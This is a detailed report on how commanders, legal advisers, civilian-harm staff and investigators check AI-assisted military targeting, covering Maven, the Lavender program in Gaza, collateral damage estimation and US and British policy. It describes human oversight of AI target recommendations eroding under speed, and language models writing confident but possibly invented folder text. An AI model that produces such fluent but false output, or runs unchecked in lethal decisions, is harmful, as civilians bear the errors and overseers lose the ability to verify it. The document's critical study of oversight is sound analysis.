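# Oversight of AI-assisted military strikes: what commanders, legal advisers, civilian harm units and investigators can check

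## AI-assisted strikes and the four layers that check them

Armed forces now use AI decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for the people who decide whether to strike. These systems do not release the weapon. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets once someone has activated it, with no person approving each one. With a decision-support system, an officer still has to approve the strike, and military lawyers, staff who track harm to civilians, and investigators have the job of catching errors before or after it.

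How well they can do that job is in dispute. At a hearing in September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is a useful check only if the person giving it has information that could show the target is wrong, and time to read it. Most public evidence on this comes from the United States and from Israel, whose forces used target-generating systems such as Lavender in Gaza.

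### One target from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a warehouse. The best public account of what happens next comes from a March 2026 demonstration of the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, which the software company Palantir supplies. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the demonstration, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes.

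Maven takes in many feeds at once. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, lists object detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, adds radar and intelligence reports. Some of this data is live and some is stored, so the drone's picture of the launcher is minutes old, while the database entry that describes the warehouse may be years old. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that integrated displays make it hard to find out where data came from or how good it is, so an operator may not be able to tell old data from new.

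A computer-vision model detects the launcher in the video and outputs a location, a label ("launcher") and usually a score. The score measures how well the image matches patterns in the model's training data. It is not the probability that a strike would be lawful, and it gives no information about who is inside the warehouse.

In Stanley's demonstration, a user turned such a find into a formal detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow. The next step was a set of proposed courses of action, including which aircraft or other asset would best suit the target. Officials choose one and then, in Stanley's word, "action" the target, without leaving the system.

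Woodcock and Dorsey write that Maven has incorporated the language models Claude, from Anthropic, and Grok, from xAI. Hudson, drawing on press reports, says that in the Iran war Maven and Claude processed classified intelligence, suggested coordinates and ranked targets, and that Palantir later faced the task of removing Anthropic's technology. A language model can also turn scattered reports into readable paragraphs for a draft target folder, the file of intelligence, imagery, location and estimated harm that a commander relies on to approve a target. These paragraphs read equally well whether or not they are true. Woodcock and Dorsey note that language models sometimes present invented information with full confidence, and that their ordinary sentences hide the computation that produced them.

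An analyst accepts or rejects the detection. Targeting staff build the target folder, and intelligence officers and a lawyer review it. The approving commander, the officer with delegated authority to order that strike, decides whether to go ahead, and the unit that flies the mission reviews the data one last time. Everyone after the analyst relies largely on what earlier people and software passed along.

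The Pentagon is still debating how much of this path should run on one platform. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop, for *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that a platform that comes up with targets and hands them to humans for review is fundamentally different from one on which forces do the targeting itself. Stanley's demonstration suggests that the gap between the two is already narrow. But a former official also complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched the demonstration came away mistakenly thinking AI was running the war.

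### The targeting cycle

The software works inside a procedure that is older than it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, divides the targeting cycle into six phases, which may overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance, including who may approve which targets.
2. Staff study the enemy's systems, develop particular targets and rank them.
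3. Analysts work out which weapons or other means would suit each target.
4. The commander decides on the ranked list and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results.

Maven's detections and rankings belong mostly to phase 2, and its weapon recommendations to phase 3. Phase 2 also includes two reviews, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats separately. In vetting, intelligence specialists verify the quality of the intelligence and analysis behind a target. In validation, staff check whether the target still matters to the enemy's system and whether attacking it would comply with the law, and they are supposed to keep checking until the strike. The two reviews catch different errors. If the target folder describes a clinic as a barracks, staff doing validation will judge it a lawful target even though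 their legal reasoning is sound, because they are relying on a false description. Only vetting, or somebody with independent knowledge of the building, can catch that error.

Targets that pass both reviews go onto a target list, or onto a restricted list if attacks on them must meet special conditions. Protected places such as schools and hospitals go onto the no-strike list, a database of sites that forces may not attack without special authority.

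The flying unit's final check is limited. Air Force doctrine makes the unit's commanders, planners and intelligence specialists responsible for the accuracy of the targeting information they receive, but it calls for an item-by-item check of impact coordinates, elevations, fuse settings and collateral damage considerations only when the data could not pass electronically between systems. On an integrated platform, it normally does. The detailed check presumably guards against copying errors and would do little to catch a wrong building whose coordinates were transmitted correctly.

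Targets are either deliberate or dynamic, depending on timing. Deliberate targets come from a list that staff prepared in advance. Dynamic targets appear during operations, too late to be included in the plan, and commanders decide on them in minutes or hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide each category in two. A launcher that planners knew about and set a time to strike is a scheduled target. If they planned the attack but had to wait for the launcher to appear, it is an on-call target, which is planned deliberately but usually struck dynamically. A launcher that was on the list but not in the current plan is an unscheduled target. One that a drone found by chance is an unanticipated target, and staff have no folder on it. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile, because a building can be a dynamic target and a truck can be a deliberate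 one.

Both categories must meet the same general intelligence standards, but the doctrine allows staff to describe a dynamic target in less detail before the strike. Under the doctrine, a target is fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. That rule is sensible for a fleeting target, but it leaves people working under time pressure to judge how much intelligence is enough.

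Deliberate targeting is safer because it allows more time to examine each target, and decision-support software can shorten that time. Hudson cites reporting that Maven and Claude let planners do in real time what used to take weeks. If so, a target may be labelled "deliberate" and be on a properly approved list without having been examined for as long as the label used to imply.

### The legal duties that each check serves

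All of these reviews exist to meet three duties in the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilian objects or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits them from attacking a military objective if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the attack would be unlawful.

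Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the duty to verify targets. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but Hudson notes that customary law also requires all feasible precautions and the cancellation of attacks that turn out to be unlawful. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, whatever technology they use.

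In the launcher example, the machine's output is more useful for some of the three duties than for others. The label "launcher" is useful evidence for distinction. For proportionality, the commander needs to know how many people are likely to be in the warehouse and how much destroying this launcher would matter. The first comes from a collateral damage estimate (a forecast, made by a set method, of civilian harm from a given weapon on a given target), and the second is a military judgment. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems and arguably cannot. No output can show that somebody took precautions, which here require a person to look at the warehouse.

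AI could help here by doing the searching, which would give staff more time to examine what it finds, and better data could make attacks more precise. Assaad and Dorsey grant that properly constrained systems might improve humanitarian outcomes. Woodcock and Dorsey are more worried. They argue that friction in the targeting process leaves room for verification, doubt and legal assessment, and they fear that once high speed becomes normal, commanders and lawyers will come to regard less checking as "feasible". Much depends on whether a force uses the time it saves to check each target or to strike more of them.

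### The Maven Smart System at scale

The US record so far points towards more targets. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage, so that analysts would not have to watch screens all day. Assaad and Dorsey recount how operators, by experimenting, repurposed a video-analysis tool for targeting. The present system puts its data on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends available weapons. DefenseScoop reports that it has cut the time between a sensor's detection and a weapon's use from hours to minutes or less. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This is convenient for users, but it may also remove an unplanned safeguard, because conflicting results from two systems with separate data can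 alert somebody to a mistake.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg designated Maven a program of record, a program with its own line in the defense budget, and told officials to complete the transition by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop, Palantir's first contract for the system, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March Maven was in use at every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. From 1 October the Marine Corps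 opened accounts to authorized personnel at every level of its covered commands.

The system's heaviest known use has been in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after one month. Stanley, in Harper, gives 13,000 targets in 38 days. Hudson repeats a news agency's count of 13,500 strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. These totals are roughly consistent, given that some are for targets and others for strikes, over slightly different periods. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. That overall pace fits the other counts, but the Grok share is less certain.

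A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Thirteen thousand in 38 days is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long each target was reviewed, because many teams work in parallel and staff had presumably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. A target struck in the first hour might have been studied for months, or it might have been chosen from a record that nobody had opened for years. Press accounts suggest the latter happened with the girls' school in Minab, which US forces apparently hit on the first day.

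Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, though he didn't say how long. He also said the Pentagon deploys these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. With this many targets, any check that requires a person to go back to the original evidence must either be done hundreds of times a day or cover only some targets.

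### The four layers

Four groups of people share the checking. The table gives their usual positions, with US practice as the model.

| Layer | When it acts | What it sees | What it can stop | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders | Before and during the strike | Target folder, collateral damage estimate, live imagery where there is any, staff advice | Any strike within their authority, until the weapon is past recall | Higher commanders, up to the defense secretary and the president |
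| Legal advisers | While staff write plans and rules, and when a target comes up for review | Target folder, rules of engagement (orders on when, against whom and on whose authority to use force), and what staff tell them | Nothing by their own order; they can object and take the objection to a more senior lawyer | The commander they advise, and senior military lawyers |
| Civilian harm mitigation units | Before strikes, on where civilians are; afterwards, on who suffered harm | Data on civilian life and protected sites, strike records, reports from outside the armed forces | Nothing by their own order; they can recommend changes to a strike or a procedure | The commander whose staff they belong to |
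| Investigators | After the strike | Whatever records survive, and witnesses; outside investigators may have only the site, survivors and public imagery | No strike that has already happened; their findings may lead to discipline, prosecution or new rules | Military ones to the commander who appointed them; outside ones to a court, a legislature, an international body or the public |

In the column on what each layer can stop, only the commander has a strong entry. Legal advisers and civilian harm staff protect civilians by persuading a commander, so they need to reach that commander in time with information that is not already in the target folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe both roles as advisory. The staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer, advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and the civil-military operations staff advise on protecting civilians and protected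 sites.

Investigators come too late to help the people a strike has hit, but their work matters for later strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a human or a machine decides. The phase 6 assessment does only part of this checking, because it mainly covers whether the strike had the effect the commander wanted. Hudson points out that civilian deaths do not automatically lead the United States to suspend the software involved or to order an independent review of its data.

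A Pentagon program office outside the four layers runs the software. Feinberg's memo promised that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability for Maven's performance. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the program, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). A legal adviser or an investigator who wanted to know how Maven had arrived at a particular score would probably have to start with the program office.

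## How approval authority is divided among command levels

People above the commander who approves a strike choose the software that finds the targets. They usually also decide which kinds of targets the force may attack and how many it strikes each day. Together these decisions, often made months before the strike, determine how many wrong targets arrive for approval and how long anyone has to review each one.

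### From the defense secretary to the operator

In the United States, approval authority starts with the president and the defense secretary, who approve the basic rules of engagement and reserve some kinds of strike for their own decision. The Pentagon also decides which software to put into operational use and which tests it must pass first. Only people at this level are well placed to catch an error that runs through all of a model's output. If a model regularly labels water trucks as fuel trucks, an analyst may correct one label without learning that colleagues elsewhere are accepting the same mistake. Somebody with test results from thousands of images can see the pattern and refuse to put the model into use.

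*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives an example from an older weapon. In 2003, US Patriot air defense batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions stopped holding. The people who designed, tested and fielded the system could have fixed this problem, which a crew could hardly have done in the middle of an engagement.

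Below the secretary, a theater commander runs the war in a region. For Iran this was Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command. The theater commander chooses categories of targets, adds detail to the rules of engagement, sets the pace and delegates the authority to approve strikes. A rule might let a colonel approve attacks on launchers in open desert but require a general to approve any attack in a city. This is also the level where someone can catch errors that show up only over a whole campaign. If a ranking model keeps moving easily photographed targets to the top of the list, each strike may look reasonable, and only someone who compares the list with the campaign's aims will notice that the force is hitting the wrong things.

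Component commanders lead the air, land, naval or special operations forces within the theater. They turn priorities into daily missions and decide how many analysts, lawyers and aircraft to assign to them. Their staff review queued strikes together, so they can notice that the same building is queued under two names, or that three strikes surround one apartment block, each with a low estimate of harm. They can also see when the queue is growing and slow it down.

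The approving commander, who may be the component commander or an officer well below that level, decides whether to approve an individual strike. This is the person who can catch a conflict between the target folder and the current scene, such as a playground next to a building that the folder lists as a barracks.

The operator (a pilot, a drone crew or a missile crew) acts last and can catch what changes after approval, such as a bus that stops beside the target. How much the operator sees depends on the weapon. A drone crew may watch the target until impact, while sailors who launch a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometers away do not see it.

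### Error rates and workload

The best public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The gap has probably narrowed as computer vision has improved, but nobody outside the program can confirm this.

Suppose that 60 percent of an AI system's detections are correct and a team reviews 1,000 of them. If the team catches nine in ten of the 400 wrong detections, it misses 40. Then suppose a senior commander doubles the pace without adding staff, and the hurried team catches only eight in ten. It now receives 800 wrong detections and misses 160, four times as many as before. Later reviews would stop some of these, but neither the reviewers nor the commander who signs off on the strikes chose the system's accuracy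 or the pace.

Senior leaders like these systems partly because they need fewer people. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares a team of 20 using Maven with the roughly 2,000 people who did similar targeting work in 2003. Kane and Chaudhry add that intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 20 people shared that load, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News that the question was how fast to "run with scissors", and that the present approach was to sprint.

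Some writers conclude that responsibility should move up the chain of command with these decisions. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), on drones in Ukraine, proposes that commanders answer mainly for which program they select and the area where they let it operate. For systems that act alone, this seems right to me as far as it goes, because it would put responsibility on people who can see error rates.

 

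A map drawn last week cannot show a bus that stops beside the target today, so someone still has to review each strike individually when there is time.

### The collateral damage estimate

Whether a strike needs approval from a higher command depends on a numerical estimate of collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method in a 2012 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. Staff draw a hazard area around the aim point, using tables that give a radius for each weapon, and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. They then work through up to five increasingly detailed levels of analysis, and can stop once nothing civilian remains inside the area.

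1. Staff positively identify the target, establish what it is for, and check a wide hazard area for civilian objects and no-strike sites.
2. They compare the size of the target with the accuracy of the general type of weapon, to see whether likely misses would still land on the target.
3. They pick a particular warhead and fuse, which usually gives a smaller hazard area.
4. They refine the estimate with the construction of nearby buildings and the way the weapon would arrive. A bomb that explodes below ground, for instance, throws out fewer fragments.
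5. If civilians are still at risk, they estimate how many the strike would kill or seriously injure.

At the fifth level, staff mainly multiply the floor area the weapon would affect by the number of people they expect per unit of area and by a casualty factor, the share of those people whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. The expected number of people depends on the building's use and the time of day, so staff would expect far more people in a school at ten in the morning than at midnight.

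If the casualty estimate exceeds the threshold in the rules of engagement, the approving commander has to refer the strike to a higher commander. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Marc Garlasco, who then worked on targeting at the Pentagon, a strike expected to kill about 30 civilians had to go to the defense secretary or the president. The threshold only determines who decides, so a strike above it can be lawful. A strike below it can still be unlawful if the target has little military value or isn't military at all.

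The method also doesn't cover weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions from stored fuel or ammunition, or passers-by whose presence staff could not reasonably predict. Its physics comes from models and weapons tests, and is probably more reliable than its count of the people in a building, which comes from intelligence. A wrong label or an old database entry can do the most damage to that count.

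### A wrong count that stays below the threshold

This calculation uses invented numbers for the earlier example of the missile launcher beside the warehouse. The database lists the warehouse as storage. The weapon would affect 1,200 square meters of its floor, where staff expect 0.4 people per 100 square meters, or about five people in total. With a casualty factor of one half, the estimate is 2.4 casualties. This is below the threshold of 10, so the approving commander may decide alone.

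In fact, displaced families moved in a month ago. There are now eight people per 100 square meters, or 96 in all, and the same calculation gives 48 casualties. An estimate of 48 would have sent the strike to a senior commander, whose staff could have asked for new imagery, a smaller weapon or a delay until the launcher moved. The commander and staff never hear about the strike because the mistaken occupancy entry, which put the families at risk, also made the strike look routine.

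The language model's description in the folder, "storage building, low occupancy", and the estimate of 2.4 both come from the same database entry. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either is right, though the approving commander may find it reassuring.

Overestimates are safer. If staff wrongly believe that an empty warehouse is full, the strike goes to a higher command level, where more people examine it. Senior officers therefore see the overestimates but miss the underestimates, and may conclude that the estimates are too cautious. To find an underestimate, they would have to review some strikes that fell below the threshold.

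A threshold for single strikes also doesn't limit total civilian casualties. The Iran war averaged about 340 targets a day. At that rate, an estimate of two civilian casualties per target would add up to about 680 a day, even though each strike would be well below a threshold of 10.

### How thresholds and delegations have moved

Raising the level of expected civilian harm at which a strike needs senior approval lets lower-ranking officers approve more strikes, without any change to the software. In the best-documented case, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. The limit had sometimes been five, and only rarely ten or more.

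According to the same report, another early order allowed strikes across Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but the military leadership removed that cap within days. A daily cap can restrict the combined risk from many strikes with low estimates of civilian harm, which a limit on each strike can't, although officers may also treat it as a quota. From November 2023 the leadership tightened some rules, including by halving the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. The new limit was still higher than was usual before the war.

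The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, and that the conflict was hardly comparable with others.

The looser limits coincided with a much longer list of targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers put its error rate at 10 percent. The Israeli military disputes aspects of that reporting. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and whoever approved the system for use had accepted roughly that many errors. An officer given one name from the list would need separate evidence to tell whether that person was listed by mistake.

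The United States has published no comparable numbers for its recent campaigns. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased limits on commanders' authority to order airstrikes and raids outside conventional war zones. ProPublica later reported, based on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous, that President Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. It also cites counts of US strikes in Somalia, which rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. The new delegations may have contributed to the increase, but a decision to fight harder there would also have led to more strikes.

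There is a reasonable case for delegating approval. An officer close to the operation may know the area better than a general on another continent, and a mobile launcher may drive away while a request goes up the chain. Critics of extra civilian protection rules made a similar argument to ProPublica, saying that more oversight could make commanders slower to adapt. The case for delegation depends partly on the lower-ranking officer knowing more, so it is weaker when both officers would be looking at the same screen.

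### Directive 3000.09 and software that recommends targets

The main US policy on human judgment in the use of weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People who authorize or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

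*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) explains why the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners and governments use. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, US officials argued that an operator can fully control a weapon and still use it with poor judgment. They wanted people to judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and said the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. This flexibility is sensible for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but it makes a breach hard to prove because the US directive sets no minimum that applies everywhere.

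Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, objects to this and wants Congress to define the key terms in law. Deveraux (2026) wants the Pentagon to spell out what appropriate judgment means for commanders at different levels, rather than concentrate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. A theater commander would then at least know what to decide before handing a system to a captain.

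The directive also requires top Pentagon officials to approve most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, first before formal development and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. According to Lawfare, the review's scope was unclear before 2023, and some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to building autonomous systems. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

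Testing duties apply more widely. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, show that the system works as intended against an enemy who adapts, and test again after significant changes. People must also be able to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies.

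Software that only recommends targets probably falls outside most of these rules. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon system under the directive, because people approve its targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions much like Maven's, such as cueing and prioritizing targets, but only as functions of a weapon system, and Maven is a separate platform that passes information to people. The directive's testing rules therefore cover a missile that misidentifies a truck in flight, but may not cover software that misidentifies the truck a day earlier. Albert points out that the person approving the strike would find such an early error very hard to identify.

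According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would address this gap by extending the policy to AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the older process had built-in checks because many planners with different expertise took part, whereas an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes instead to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that can select targets and direct weapons without an operator. The wider definition would prepare for the next generation of systems but might still not cover a platform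 on which a person clicks "approve" each time.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As the deadline approached, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* urged officials to do more than redefine autonomy. No revised text appears to have become public since. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defense bill that would write the 2023 directive into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

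### The January 2026 strategy and the testing offices

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which aims at an "AI-first" force, created a Barrier Removal Board at the Pentagon that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. Whether the directive is law therefore matters more than it used to. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most capable AI models available, known as frontier models, within 30 days of their release. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors must now accept "any lawful use" of their models.

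Some of the barriers deserved to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry call much of the removal overdue and write that a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, during which a model may change several times. They would speed up these cybersecurity checks but insist on keeping a separate test of whether the system does what its vendor claims. They say that no Pentagon office can now run such tests on the scale it needs.

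Two Pentagon offices might evaluate military AI, but both have lost staff. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently tests weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half and allowed seven days to carry out the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office began building better evaluation procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. NSPM-11 calls for reliable and controllable AI but provides no money and names no office to check for it. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three.

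The Pentagon therefore relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the software. This is a serious weakness in the top layer of oversight, and an approving commander cannot make up for it, because nobody can measure a model's error rate from one folder in a few minutes. A legal weapons review before fielding would need the same missing test results.

### The new doctrine on AI in targeting

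The Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a technology company's blog post that draws on a Bloomberg report of 25 June. The public still has only the 2018 edition. Albert, also relying on press reports, quotes the new text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the older approach, a human "in the loop" initiates the action. Albert thinks the change reduces that person to a monitor, and calls it a step in the wrong direction, particularly since the doctrine is also meant to "increase the tempo of operations".

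If a strike needs approval, a distracted or doubtful officer stops it by not signing, but the same hesitation lets it go ahead when the officer is only monitoring. Automation bias would make the officer even less likely to intervene.

But it's unclear how far the doctrine goes. "Actions" could mean strikes, or it could mean software sending a drone to take a second look, which would help protect civilians. Wondrasek writes that monitors hold a veto and may have only seconds to use it, though none of the passages he quotes contains such a time limit. He also quotes the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". According to CSET, Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions. The demonstrations of Maven so far are consistent with that.

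### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's equivalent policy is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the policy's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and the current version dates from 13 November 2024. "Appropriate" is as flexible here as in the American directive, so an officer could defend a very short review under either.

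The British policy is wider in scope because it covers AI across defense, including software that recommends targets, whether or not anyone calls that software a weapon. The main parts of the Ministry of Defence must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and the riskiest projects need approval from senior officials or ministers. This approval rule resembles a casualty threshold, except that it applies to a whole system before anyone uses it. It has a similar weakness, because a team can keep the decision at a low level by rating its own project as low-risk.

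## What an approving commander can verify before a strike

An approving commander can find some of the mistakes in a target folder by reading it carefully. Any reader would miss others, because the evidence of them is in a test report or database that the commander never sees.

### Checks that need only the folder

In the example of the missile launcher beside the warehouse, the commander can ask four questions and expect answers within minutes.

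| Question | Where the commander can look | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the imagery? | The date on each picture | What has changed since, and what goes on indoors |
| How many sources support the description? | The folder's list of images, intercepted calls and informants' reports | Whether several of them repeat one original report |
| Is the target on or near a no-strike site? | A search of the no-strike list around the coordinates | Whether the list is up to date |
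| Are civilians there now? | Live video, if an aircraft is overhead | Who is inside the building |

These checks are quick. Reading the date on a picture takes seconds, and if the last picture of the warehouse is a year old, the commander has a good reason to ask for another. The question about civilians is the hardest to answer because a camera above a building can't show the people inside. Software may estimate the number instead. In Gaza, according to people quoted in a report that the NZ Herald carried, the Israeli military estimated civilian numbers with data-mining software that combined image recognition on drone video with a tally of phones connecting to cell towers. An officer who used such a count to check an AI-generated target would be checking one model with another, and the count could miss small children, who rarely carry phones.

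### Errors that the folder hides

A commander can't work out from the folder what a model's score means. Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. A model finds 90 of the launchers but also mislabels 99 of the other vehicles, or 1 percent, so fewer than half of its 189 detections are real. In an area where 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the same model would produce 900 correct detections and 90 false ones, so 91 percent would be real. A single detection could look identical on the commander's screen in both areas, so the commander needs test results from similar terrain to interpret it.

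The commander also cannot see the training data. A model that learned from pictures of launchers in open desert may do badly in a port full of cranes, but the folder contains only the model's conclusion about this vehicle. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer reading one target's file would have been unlikely to discover this.

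Sources that appear separate may share one origin. Two independent sources that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong only one time in a hundred, but if the second repeats the first, the chance stays at one in ten. For example, an intercepted call might lead to an analyst's note, a second agency's report and a language model's summary that mentions "multiple reports". The commander would count three documents, all based on that one call. Asking the analyst might clear this up, if the analyst knows where each report came from and has time to answer.

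### The Lavender case

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is the most detailed public account of officers reviewing AI-generated targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described a program, also called Lavender, that analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned the characteristics of known members and looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests some signs of membership, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

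Before this war, officers who wanted to bomb a militant at home had to cross-check that he was a senior figure and find out where he lived and when he was there. They could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October 2023 the army extended such attacks to junior members, and four of the officers said Lavender marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had a link to Hamas. The army then authorized sweeping use of the list. The officers said nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name any more. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. An examination of collateral damage followed.

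A 10 percent error rate implies roughly 3,700 wrong names. If the sample contained 400 names, the usual margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the full list could contain 2,600 to 4,800 errors. Checking for a male voice could remove only the women wrongly listed, and B. said most mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Software that tracked the phone to a family home would presumably have made the phone's new user look like a confirmed target.

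The error rate could also change without the approving commander noticing. B. said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it had too few targets, and that a broader definition of an operative included police and civil defense workers. The error rate in a sample of high-scoring names is a poor guide to the rate among lower-scoring ones. If 90 percent of 20,000 names are correct, and a lower cutoff adds 10,000 names of which 70 percent are correct, the number of errors rises from 2,000 to 5,000. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent.

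Another of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team, said the training data included civil defense workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the staff who checked the sample used the term the same way, they counted some civilians as correct identifications, and the true error rate was above 10 percent.

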